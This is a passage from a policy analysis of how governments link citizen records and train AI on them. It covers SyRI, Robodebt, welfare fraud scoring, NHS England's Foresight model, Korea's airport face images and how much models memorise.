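In 2021 the federal parliament gave the number a second purpose. The Identification Number Act adds it to about 50 registers, including those for residents, driving licences, pensions and health insurance, to spare people who apply for a service from submitting documents that another authority already holds. The number's original limits did not prevent this, because a parliament can widen a purpose that an earlier one set.

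The new law lets officials use the number mainly to match records for public services and for a register-based census, and it makes misuse a crime. Before agencies in different areas of government exchange data, an intermediary must check that the type of exchange is permitted. People can see exchanges involving their number through an online "data cockpit".

Germany's data protection authorities opposed the plan and recommended sector numbers on the Austrian model, which the government rejected as too complex and too slow to build. Opponents say the tax number is now the uniform identifier that the court warned about. The government replies that the intermediaries and the list of purposes keep the registers separate. Both arguments have some merit, but the German statute is unusual in restricting the use of the number to join records. Training a general model is not on the list of purposes,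 so officials could not use the number to assemble the training data unless parliament amended the law.

### Why Britain still has no common number

According to the Institute for Government, Britain's Identity Documents Act 2010 repealed a 2006 ID card law and scrapped its database. Biometric Update's *Committee calls for national debate on UK single digital identifier plan* reports that a House of Commons committee still argued in 2019 that a single number for each citizen could transform the efficiency of government, but asked for a public debate first.

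In September 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital ID that every employee would have to hold, but he dropped the requirement in January 2026. In the consultation that followed, *Making public services work for you with your digital identity* (2026), the Cabinet Office explained that officials cannot tell when the same person is using different services because people have several numbers. The government was therefore considering a "universal unique identifier" that departments would use behind the scenes, possibly only for people who chose to have the ID. It ruled out a single database of everything the government holds about a person and accepted that sharing would need legal powers and safeguards.

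The Royal Statistical Society, in its *RSS Response to Digital ID consultation*, saw digital ID as a chance to improve the quality of administrative data. Big Brother Watch, in its *BBW response to the Cabinet Office Digital ID consultation* (2026), objected to basing joined-up services on one identifier, and pointed to reports that criminals had sold Aadhaar records online for as little as £6. In a House of Lords debate covered in Westminster Brief's *Digital ID*, a speaker cited press reports that the health and education secretaries would withhold some of their data.

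In May the government announced a Digital Access to Services Bill to create the ID and "aid public sector join-up", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). In July the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped the scheme, as Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026) reported. Dunlop and Rutter (2026), in *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, assume that the bill was dropped too, since civil servants were still preparing it. Parliament never considered the bill, so Britain has no digital ID statute.

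The Cabinet Office had still planned to move all central government services to GOV.UK One Login, a shared sign-in, by the end of 2027, and Dunlop and Rutter presume this work will continue. A shared account could identify its user across departments. It would be a poor basis for a population model because it would miss people who never sign in, who are likely to be older and poorer than average. The voluntary identifier would have had the same weakness, which may have protected people from pooling better than any promise to keep databases separate.

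### What the courts tested

The rulings in India, Jamaica and Kenya concerned enrolment, identity checks and the safeguards around a register. None decided whether a government may train AI on the records that a common number connects, and some of their grounds apply to training better than others.

The Jamaican objection to compulsory ID applies poorly to AI training. Making the ID voluntary satisfies the objection, but people must still file tax returns, and a model can learn from those returns whether or not anyone carries a card. The Kenyan demand for a regulatory framework is also easy to meet, since a government can write regulations that allow training.

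Proportionality is more useful to a challenger. The Indian judges asked whether the purpose of each link justified imposing it on everyone, and the same question applies to each register in a training set. But they upheld the tax link because the state was targeting a specific fraud, so a narrow fraud model would have a better chance of being upheld than a general one.

Of these requirements, only the impact assessment would force a government to disclose a training plan beforehand, at least to its regulator. Ngaah also applied it to records that the state had gathered before the duty existed, and nearly every register a government might want to use predates the duty. But a government can comply by doing the assessment properly, and Kenya's delays arose because officials had not done one.

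## What happened when welfare-fraud matching was challenged?

The Indian judges let the state link Aadhaar to tax records because the link was meant to catch a particular fraud. Governments make the same argument for matching records to find people who claim benefits they are not owed. In the Netherlands and Australia, two large schemes of this kind ended after court challenges. The legal grounds differed, and neither government had to stop linking records.

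### How SyRI flagged people

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) was a Dutch system that searched linked records for signs of benefit, tax and employment fraud. It grew out of cruder projects. In one, launched in 2005, officials compared water consumption with household details in 65 municipalities to check how people on social assistance were really living. After the data protection authority criticised this, investigators built a closed environment called the "black box", where they linked records and developed risk profiles from the results until 2010. Parliament gave the practice its own legal basis from 2014, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

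The rules let officials use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, education funding, permits, fines and benefits. Health insurers' data was the most restricted, because officials could learn only whether someone was insured. Municipalities, the benefit agencies, the tax administration, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could take part. Police and prosecutors could not supply records or start a project, but they could ask for the results.

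A project began when two or more of these bodies asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI, naming the data, fraud indicators and risk model they wanted to use. A separate foundation then joined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Its software gave each person or address points for each indicator present, and more for rarer ones. One possible indicator was a claimant who received social assistance as a single person and a healthcare allowance as part of a couple. Those scoring above a fixed cut-off became potential hits.

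The foundation decoded only the hits and sent them to analysts at the inspectorate, who removed false positives and chose whom to report. The foundation had to destroy its remaining files within four weeks. The bodies involved could use a risk report for up to two years, though not as the sole basis for a penalty. Nobody had to tell the people concerned that a report existed.

Officials launched only five projects under the 2014 rules, all in what the government accepted were problem districts.

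### Why the court struck down the SyRI rules

Privacy groups and a trade union federation challenged the legislation, and the court ruled on 5 February 2020 that it breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges still accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing social need, citing uncontested estimates of at least €153 million a year in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI had caught hardly anyone, but the judges held that a state need not prove beforehand that such a system works. They also found the law's list of purposes specific enough.

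The system's secrecy counted most heavily against it. The government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, saying people would change their behaviour to avoid them. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree and did not learn from data. The judges accepted that officials were not using deep learning at the time, but could not check how the tree worked, and the law left room for deep learning later. A person could hardly contest a risk report without knowing that it existed or what had triggered it. No one could tell whether the model was flagging people because they were poor or had an immigrant background.

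The other main fault was that nobody independent reviewed a project as a whole. Each participating body judged whether its own data was necessary, but none had to ask whether combining the files went too far. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. Officials had assessed the privacy effects of the legislation once, before the GDPR applied, and had not done so for individual projects.

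The Hague District Court was careful not to condemn record linkage itself. The government had cited earlier Dutch rulings that let officials match files to choose whom to inspect. The judges did not disagree with those rulings but distinguished them because they concerned limited data sets and risk profiles with objective reasons behind them. They declared the SyRI provisions non-binding but left in force section 64 of the same act, which lets public bodies exchange data to combat fraud. They also refused to order the government to publish its risk models or destroy all the data it had gathered, calling the second request too general.

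The government did not appeal. *OpenGlobalRights' Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* finds it "somewhat disappointing" that the court accepted the need for fraud detection so readily. That acceptance makes the ruling easier for a future government to satisfy. That government could use less data, publish its indicators and have an independent body approve each project. It might keep some indicators secret, since the judges objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards" to compensate for it.

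### The Dutch law on data-sharing partnerships

The Dutch parliament passed a broader law in 2024, which took effect on 1 March 2025. It lets named groups of public bodies, and in some cases private ones, process data together, but it does not revive SyRI. The Dutch government's *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) lists four existing partnerships, which deal with financial crime, organised crime, unexplained wealth and people with complex care or safety problems.

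Several safeguards in the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024) address the SyRI judgment almost point by point. Each partnership must have a committee that advises on whether new kinds of processing are lawful. A partnership that analyses data automatically must explain its patterns and indicators to the public, and a human must check how a result came about before anyone receives it. The partnership may not use algorithms whose results people cannot trace and check. Under the accompanying decree, only the partnership on unexplained wealth may carry out automated analysis (Staatscourant, 2024).

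In other respects the law goes further than SyRI did. Participants must normally supply any data they hold in the designated categories that the partnership needs, and the partnership may keep it for up to five years. The participants also appoint the legality committee themselves, unless the government makes other rules. The data protection authority opposed several drafts of the law. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reports that the union federation FNV and a council representing benefit claimants fear a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Their fear is reasonable, because that scandal centered on how officials treated people once they were under suspicion, and a rule about explaining algorithms only partly addresses that.

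### What Australia's 1990 Act allowed

Australia had regulated welfare matching long before the Netherlands did. The Australian Government's *Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990* (2016) sets out how the tax office and the welfare agencies may compare records using tax file numbers, which are Australians' tax identifiers. The welfare agencies send a matching unit the names, family details, incomes and tax file numbers of claimants. The tax office adds declared incomes from up to four previous financial years. The unit looks for inconsistencies and tells each agency only about the ones that concern it.

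The Act allows officials to run at most nine matching cycles a year, one at a time, and they must finish each within two months. An agency has to destroy a result within 90 days unless it decides to act on it or investigate. Before cutting a benefit or recovering an overpayment, it must normally send the claimant the details and allow 28 days for a reply. It may not keep the information afterwards in a separate permanent register of individuals. An official who discloses the information without authority risks two years in prison.

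The Australian scheme nicknamed Robodebt ran mostly outside these limits. The welfare department matched people by details such as name and birth date, treated the exchanges as falling outside the 1990 Act and followed a voluntary protocol instead. For each year, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, it sent the tax office a file of everyone who had received a payment or owed it money, along with their partners. The tax office sent back the pay figures that employers had reported for each person.

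### How averaging created false debts

The department had matched records like this for years, and staff checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings (2023)*. From July 2016 an online system took over most of that work and was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week. It compared what claimants had told the department with what their employers had told the tax office. Claimants reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figure was for the whole year, so the software divided it by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount each fortnight.

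Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, earning A$26,000 by the end of the financial year in June. To keep the sums simple, say the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. She correctly reported no income while she was claiming, so she owes nothing.

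The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. At that income, her benefit would have been A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100), or A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, for a debt of A$5,850. That debt would be correct if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, but the annual total is the same either way, and people who claim unemployment benefits are especially likely to have worked for only part of a year.

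The records had been linked correctly, since the tax record did belong to her. The false debt came from an inference that the data could not support. Claimants could correct the figures, but this often meant finding payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't, or never saw the letter, the department could use the average as proof. Previously, staff had asked employers for details when a claimant could not supply them.

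In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid, after the government conceded that an averaged income alone could not show that the claimant owed anything. The government ended the scheme in 2020, cancelled every debt that relied on averaging and settled a class action. It had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, which it refunded. It added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

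### What the Royal Commission found

Commissioner Catherine Holmes, a former judge, published her findings in July 2023. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage quoted by Albanese. Much of the report covers how ministers and civil servants went ahead with averaging when they had reason to doubt that it was lawful.

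Holmes's findings on the matching matter more for pooled records, because they concern what happened before the software calculated anything. King (2023), in *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*, reports that she saw a "serious question" about whether the tax office had lawfully disclosed the income data. The national auditor, ANAO, notes that she found possible breaches of the Privacy Act in the exchanges. The matching protocol required the department to destroy information it did not use, according to IAPP's *Privacy insights from Australian Royal Commission's Robodebt investigation*, and an expert who examined the process for the inquiry found that it lacked proper governance and controls.

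No court has ruled on whether those data exchanges were lawful. The Federal Court did not need to, because the debts were invalid regardless of how the department had obtained the figures. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) advised the government to get legal advice on the whole chain of exchanges, which were still operating, and to check every matching protocol. It also recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear way to seek review, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

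The Australian government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and said it would consider a law on automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Without such a law, general privacy rules may not be enough. Hildenbrand argues in *Robodebt and Novel Data Technologies in the Public Sector* that Australia's data protection laws fall short of European ones for public-sector AI, and that human rights laws, which only some states and territories have, could fill part of the gap.

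### Schemes that are still running

**Denmark.** Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), created by statute in 2012, pays most of the country's benefits. In 2021 it paid about 241 billion kroner to 2.4 million people. According to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), it reportedly used some 60 algorithms in 2019 to flag likely fraud. Danish law lets it merge personal data from other public registers for this purpose, and UDK told Amnesty that the practice was "legally grounded", Computer Weekly reports. Amnesty argues that the system discriminates against migrants, disabled people and people on low incomes, and may amount to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act prohibits.

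UDK gave Amnesty redacted documents but refused a joint audit, so Amnesty could describe the models' inputs but not measure their error rates. Its claim of discrimination is therefore plausible but unproven, and UDK's denials are equally hard to check. The only Danish models known to have been abandoned were separate from UDK's. The municipality of Gladsaxe, for instance, tried to predict which children were at risk by combining more than 200 indicators from unemployment, health and social records. That project ended in 2019 after a public backlash rather than a court ruling.

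France's family benefits agency, CNAF, gives each household that receives payments a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it is being overpaid, and directs inspectors to high-scoring households. French social security law allows CNAF to check claims and obtain data from other public bodies, including the tax authorities. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions of the scoring algorithm, in which low income, unemployment and receiving certain benefits raised the score. In 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, arguing that it was discriminatory and used too much personal data.

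CNAF argues that the score does not cut anyone's benefits, because an inspector examines the file first. The SyRI judgment weakens that argument somewhat, since the Dutch judges found that a risk report significantly affected people's private lives even if no penalty followed. But that ruling does not bind French courts, and CNAF can answer that it has disclosed more about its method than the Dutch ministry did.

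The United Kingdom's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs of breaking the rules, such as savings above the limit. The power applies at first to universal credit, pension credit and employment and support allowance. Banks return details of the accounts they find but may not include transactions. Officials must then investigate before they decide anything, and an independent reviewer reports on how the power works. Most of the data therefore stays with the banks, although they have to search the accounts of people whom nobody suspects.

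The DWP also uses its own models. In 2024 it emerged that about two thirds of the housing benefit claims that one system had ranked as high risk over three years were correct. An internal assessment of another model, which flags requests for advance payments of universal credit, found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The DWP considers this acceptable because a member of staff always makes the final decision. That check can prevent a wrongful refusal, but people in the groups the model flags too often still wait longer and have to answer more questions.

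### How strong is the case for matching?

The DWP estimated that it overpaid £9.5 billion in the year to March 2025, or 3.3% of benefit spending, and Britain's National Audit Office has qualified the department's accounts for decades because of fraud and error. France's national auditor refused to certify the family benefits accounts for 2022, citing about €5.8 billion in uncorrected errors. Many of these losses result from honest mistakes rather than fraud, and a good match can catch those early too, before a claimant builds up a debt.

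Auditors mostly measure what governments lose, and far fewer audited figures exist for what matching recovers. The British government forecast that its 2025 Act would save £1.5 billion over five years. Australia's experience is a reason for caution about such forecasts, because ministers expected Robodebt to save billions and it cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

Better evidence comes from the National Fraud Initiative, a British exercise that compares lists from many public bodies to find, for example, pensions still being paid to people who have died. Its organisers reported that it prevented or detected about £510 million of fraud and error in the two years to March 2024. This official estimate includes future losses avoided, but the matches are simple to verify because officials can check a death against a register, whereas a risk score only identifies cases to investigate.

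The statute behind the initiative allows officials to look for patterns, but not to identify traits or behaviour that suggest "nothing more than" a person's potential to commit fraud in future. This separates matching from scoring more clearly than the SyRI legislation did, and it would rule out training a model on these lists to predict who will commit fraud.

### Could officials reuse the data for training?

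The Dutch judges stopped the scoring of linked records, and the Australian case stopped decisions that relied on averaged income. Neither ruling stopped agencies from exchanging data, so a government that wanted to train AI on welfare and tax records would still have lawful ways to combine them. Whether it could then use them for training depends mainly on the rules about what the data may be used for and when it must be deleted.

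SyRI's rules allowed a limited form of learning. Participants had to tell the minister which risk reports had led to results, and the inspectorate could adjust the risk model in response. The Hague District Court distinguished between developing risk profiles and using them, and accepted for the purposes of the case that officials were not developing any from the linked files. But it counted their legal power to do so as part of the intrusion. Training would also have been difficult because data on people who were not flagged, which a model needs for comparison, had to be destroyed within weeks.

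The Dutch partnerships may keep data for longer and must use feedback to improve their indicators. They must delete or anonymise the data within five years. An anonymised file could become training data for another project, if records this detailed can be anonymised at all. The ban on results that nobody can trace would also make it difficult for a partnership to analyse data with a large neural network.

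Australia's 1990 Act has the most precise rule on adjusting matching software. If a welfare agency thinks a sample of matches contains errors, it may suggest a change to the matching algorithm, and the matching unit can adjust it and run the match again. The agency must destroy the sample as soon as practicable once the matching is complete. Officials may tune the software for the current match, but the Act gives them no general authority to build a training set, and its ban on permanent registers would be a strong argument against one. Robodebt's data exchanges ran outside the Act, so their destruction rule came from a protocol, which agencies can rewrite without parliament's approval.

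Under the GDPR's purpose rules, a benefits agency could more easily justify using matched records to train a fraud model than a general model. But even where the law permits training, fraud-control data can be poorly suited to it. Officials only know whether a claim was false if someone investigated it, and SyRI's investigators looked only in poorer districts. A model trained on their results would partly learn where inspectors had been sent. The usual remedy is to check a random sample of claims and train on those, as CNAF has done with several thousand files. This also requires far fewer people's records than a standing pool would.

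## Have governments already trained AI on whole-population records?

A population model needs records on nearly everyone, unlike a fraud score. Researchers in Denmark have trained one on national registers. Researchers in England trained another, called Foresight, on the health records of about 57 million people, inside a computing environment run by NHS England, the public body that manages the health service. In South Korea, the Justice Ministry gave private companies about 170 million images of travellers' faces to develop an identification system for airports. In both England and South Korea, people objected that the state had collected the data for a different purpose. NHS England paused Foresight, and the Korean ministry paid a small fine.

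### What Foresight learned from

Foresight learned from dated medical events, such as admissions, diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* likens it to auto-complete for medical timelines, because it predicts each patient's next event. The data covered November 2018 to December 2023 and contained more than 10 billion events (roughly 175 per person) of over 40,000 types. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the project used Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power, and NHS England says neither could see the data or the model.

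The researchers, from University College London and King's College London, used 29 datasets. These are listed in *CCU078*, a register entry from the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), and include records from general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors), hospital visits, dispensed medicines, maternity care, mental health services and deaths. None contains tax or benefits records, so Foresight combines fewer kinds of record than the invented country wants to, although it covers almost as many people.

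The researchers had a good reason to want everyone's records rather than a sample. When NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025) announced the pilot, Chris Tomlinson, who co-led the research, argued that a model can only help patients with a given condition if its training data includes that condition. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about 570 of the 57 million records, but in only five or six records in a 1% sample.

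### The permission it relied on

The GP records came from a collection that began in the pandemic. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 lets the health secretary direct NHS England to collect information, and the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020 used this power to gather coded data from GP practices. NHS England could share that data only for COVID-19 research, as its privacy director explains in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026).

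Foresight operated under a single data sharing agreement between NHS England and a consortium of academic organisations, rather than an agreement of its own. The health minister Baroness Merron describes the shared agreement, for a programme led by Health Data Research UK, in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025). Each project under it needed approval from the consortium's board and from NHS England's representative, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*. The oversight committee also had to list the projects and report to NHS England every quarter. Foresight was approved on 22 December 2023.

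Critics say this skipped the usual independent checks. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO from a medical privacy campaign group, points out that the published minutes of NHS England's data advisory group contain no discussion of the plan to train the model. NHS England had a representative in the approval process, but a panel of doctors' representatives had considered only the general programme. The panel discussed the umbrella agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, more than two years before Foresight's approval.

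It is harder to say whether Foresight was COVID-19 research. In the register, the researchers mention predicting who would catch the disease or die of it, and making quick forecasts in future pandemics. They also promise "a single model for all diseases in all individuals", simulated clinical trials and a contribution to "UK Sovereign foundation models". NHS England lists uses beyond COVID-19 as a future step, which implies that the researchers had not yet gone beyond COVID-19.

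Using such broad data does not count against the researchers, because heart disease and diabetes affect how ill people become with COVID-19. But the model uses the same weights to predict COVID-19 admissions and heart attacks. After training, the limit on the model's purpose could restrict only the questions the researchers asked it, and patients could not see those questions.

### The doctors' complaint and the pause

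The researchers announced Foresight on 7 May 2025. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners responded that they had not known researchers were training an AI model on records that GP practices had supplied for work on COVID-19. Through their joint IT committee, they asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England defended its governance as strict and did not concede breaking any rule.

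GPs had a legal as well as a professional stake in the matter because they are data controllers, who share legal responsibility for how others use their patients' records. In RCGP (2025), the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

In June NHS England also ended the consortium's separate approval route. According to medConfidential, the data advisory group then examined the consortium's pending projects and did not support most of them. This is good evidence that the old route was more lenient than the normal one, but weaker evidence that the projects were improper, because the group later gave qualified advice on eight of them after the applicants revised their cases.

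### Why removing names did not settle the matter

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, described the records as "anonymised", but NHS England used the more cautious term "de-identified". It had replaced each patient's name, address, birth date and NHS number with a code that still linked that patient's records to one another.

medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. Her own birth date is missing from the data, but the dates of her maternity care are not. The period that Foresight covers allows more than 300 million combinations of three birth dates at least ten months apart. Even if 100,000 women had three children in those years, the chance that another woman shared all three of her dates would be roughly one in 3,500. A relative or neighbour who knew the children's birthdays, and who could search the data, could find her and read the rest of her history,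 including any mental health care.

NHS England answers that hardly anyone can search the data. Only approved researchers can enter the secure environment, and staff check results before release. These controls make misuse much less likely, and no one has reported that a researcher looked for a particular patient. But they do not make the data anonymous. Under ICO guidance, which medConfidential quotes, pseudonymised data is still personal data. NHS England (2026) now calls the GP collection personal data in its public notice. The researchers therefore still needed a legal basis and a compatible purpose under the GDPR.

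The terms of the collection also mattered, because deleting a name from a record does not change why the state was allowed to collect it. NHS England acknowledges in *GP Data for Consented Research service* that the pandemic direction "only applies" to COVID-19 purposes.

People in England can opt out of having their health data used for research and planning, but NHS England did not apply this national opt-out to the pandemic collection because COVID-19 work was exempt. It did leave out patients who had lodged a separate objection with their GP. If Foresight was really general research, the COVID-19 exemption did not cover it.

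### What has happened since

NHS England's advisers received another update on Foresight at a confidential session in August 2025, which NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025) cover in one short entry. When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about the model, the ICO withheld part of it (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

The fullest public account of the ICO's conclusions comes from medConfidential, which strongly disagrees with them. Its paper *The Adolescent Health Study* says the ICO found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. It also says the ICO accepted NHS England's view that the project served a COVID-19 purpose, and decided that NHS England, rather than Health Data Research UK, was the data controller. The group objects that Health Data Research UK had in practice decided who could use the data. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026),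 also by medConfidential, adds that the ICO's report does not seem to be public. If this account is accurate, the regulator objected to the approval process but not to the training itself.

In February 2026 the health secretary issued a new direction that lets NHS England share the pandemic GP data for research on other conditions. It covers approved studies whose participants have explicitly consented, or lack the capacity to consent and can lawfully be included. The first three applicants are UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England, which recruit volunteers. The direction does not cover Foresight, because nobody asked its 57 million patients for consent. But the health secretary made the change under existing powers and could try to use them to issue a broader direction. Doctors' representatives had warned that reusing the data without asking patients could damage trust, according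 to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025).

The researchers described their work in an August 2026 preprint. medConfidential quotes them as saying that, by the time of the pause, they had trained several versions, including one on the full training dataset, and had begun measuring how accurate its predictions were. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. NHS England had already written in its case study that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", but outsiders have had no results to check this against. medConfidential overstates its case when it says there is no evidence of success, because the researchers did run tests.

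The project is still on hold, and medConfidential reports that nobody has submitted it for the normal approval. In July 2025, medConfidential understood that the model was in a locked folder inside NHS England's environment. According to the preprint, the researchers cannot access their own work, which suggests the model is still there.

### The Korean airport images

South Korea's Justice Ministry runs border control and photographs travellers there. In 2019 it began work with the science ministry on an "AI identification and tracking system" for immigration checks, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups demand halt to South Korea facial recognition surveillance project*. The Justice Ministry gave companies about 170 million face images of citizens and foreigners to train and test their algorithms, without asking the people pictured.

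The project became public in October 2021, when the newspaper Hankyoreh reported on a ministry document that the lawmaker Park Joo-min had obtained. Daum News' *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process* quotes the ministry's admission that about 57.6 million of the images came from South Korean nationals. That is more than the country's population of about 52 million, so it must include several images of some travellers. Biometric Update's *Seoul shares face biometrics of 170M travelers with private firms* also stresses the lack of consent. Civil rights groups and opposition politicians demanded an end to the project. Park accepted that such a system might make immigration checks easier and help with airport security.

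In April 2022 the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, decided that the ministry had been entitled to use the images. The Immigration Act lets officials use biometric data to check travellers' identity, and the commission treated developing better software for those checks as part of the same purpose. It regarded the companies as the ministry's contractors, so the ministry did not need travellers' consent to give them the images. Its only penalty was a fine of 1 million won (about $800), because the ministry had not published that it had outsourced the work or named its contractors.

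The commission's reasoning is sound for software that compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph, since officials were already making that comparison. It is weaker for a system that tracks people through an airport, because that tracking is new. European judges would also have asked whether the companies needed all 170 million images.

### Where agencies train on less, or do not train at all

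American agencies have long trained models on their own records for narrower tasks. The IRS chooses some tax returns to audit using scoring formulas it derives from samples of audited returns. Since 2017 the Department of Veterans Affairs has used a model developed from its patients' records to flag those at high risk of suicide, so that clinicians can review their care. American law most readily allows this kind of training, in which an agency uses its own records for its existing job.

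Neither of the best-known disputes of 2025 shows that an agency built a model from citizens' records. DOGE staff reportedly fed Department of Education data into an AI system, but as far as the published accounts show, they were running a finished model, and SAVE only compares entries.

British ministers have promised a National Data Library and a Health Data Research Service to give researchers easier access to public records. These services would come before any model training, but whoever approves access to them will also decide who can train on the data. medConfidential fears that the Health Data Research Service will encourage more projects like Foresight.

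### Who noticed, and what became of the models

Regulators did not discover either of the two large projects. The researchers behind Foresight, the English project, publicised it about 16 months after its approval, and doctors recognised the source of the data. In South Korea, a lawmaker asked for documents two years after the work began. No patient or traveller could have found out from their own records that those records had been used to train a model. Project registers can help only if people know where to look. Foresight had a register entry with a plain-language summary, yet the doctors' organisations whose members had supplied the data did not know about the project.

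In England, the decisive rule was the direction's COVID-19 limit, which doctors could cite as a specific promise. The GDPR's general rules did not prevent the training, and the ICO apparently accepted the stated purpose. In South Korea, the decisive law was the Immigration Act, which favoured the ministry because its wording was broad enough for the commission to interpret it as allowing training.

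Neither regulator is known to have ordered the deletion of a model in these cases, although the Korean commission did so in January 2025 in a case involving Kakao Pay. The payment company had sent data on 40 million users to Alipay, which used it without notice or consent to build a customer score for Apple. According to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, the commission ordered the destruction of the model and imposed fines of 8.3 billion won, more than 8,000 times what the Justice Ministry paid. The companies had no lawful ground for the transfer, while the ministry had a statute. A government can therefore protect both the training and the resulting model by passing a sufficiently broad law.

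NHS England could freeze Foresight quickly because the model had never left its computers, so it had no copies to trace. A court would have had to trace them if a contractor had taken the weights away. But NHS England, the data controller, also supported the project and could let the researchers resume if it decided that their work met its rules.

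## Does privacy law still apply once records have become model weights?

The weights of Foresight, a model trained on the records of 57 million patients, are apparently still in a locked folder at NHS England. Those patients can ask a doctor to correct their medical files, but it is unclear whether they have any rights over the model. That depends on how much of their records remains in the weights and whether the law treats what remains as personal data.

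### What training does to a record

The invented country's project team turns each person's records into one dated sequence, such as a job in 2018, a diabetes diagnosis in 2019 and a benefit claim in 2021. The training software gives the model the start of the sequence, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next event. If it gives the benefit claim 2%, the software adjusts all the weights very slightly in the direction that raises that figure. It repeats this for other people. By the end, each weight is the sum of adjustments from nearly everyone, so no weight belongs to any one person.

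An official can find a person's row in a table by its number and read, change or delete it. A model has no rows, so to find out what it has retained about someone, an official must enter part of that person's history and see what the model predicts. The prediction may repeat the real record or be a guess based on similar people, and the official can't tell which from the output alone.

The weights also take up less space than the registers. If each of the country's 60 million people had as many events as Foresight's patients, there would be about 10.5 billion events. Storing each event as one of 40,000 codes would take about 20 gigabytes, while a model with a billion two-byte weights takes 2 gigabytes. The comparison is rough, because predictable histories compress well. A model of this size could probably not hold every history in full, but it has plenty of room for some.

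### How much models memorise

Most of the evidence on memorisation comes from models trained on text. Early attacks recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that, by some estimates, language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but these are averages for particular models and methods.

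A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorised it, if the passage is predictable. To measure how often this happens, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from pages dated after its training. They gave it the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage. It reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the passages from its training data and about 1.8% of the others, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. Over the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% comes from a single match, which turned out to be text that was in the training data.

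If 0.74% of the invented country's histories were equally easy to reproduce, that would be about 440,000 people. Wikipedia passages are not life histories, so this shows only that a small rate can affect many people.

Averages also hide large differences between books. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost nothing of another novel in its training data. They call a passage extractable only if a realistic number of attempts would produce it. Even for *The Da Vinci Code*, only 12.3% of the text would almost certainly come out within 100,000 attempts.

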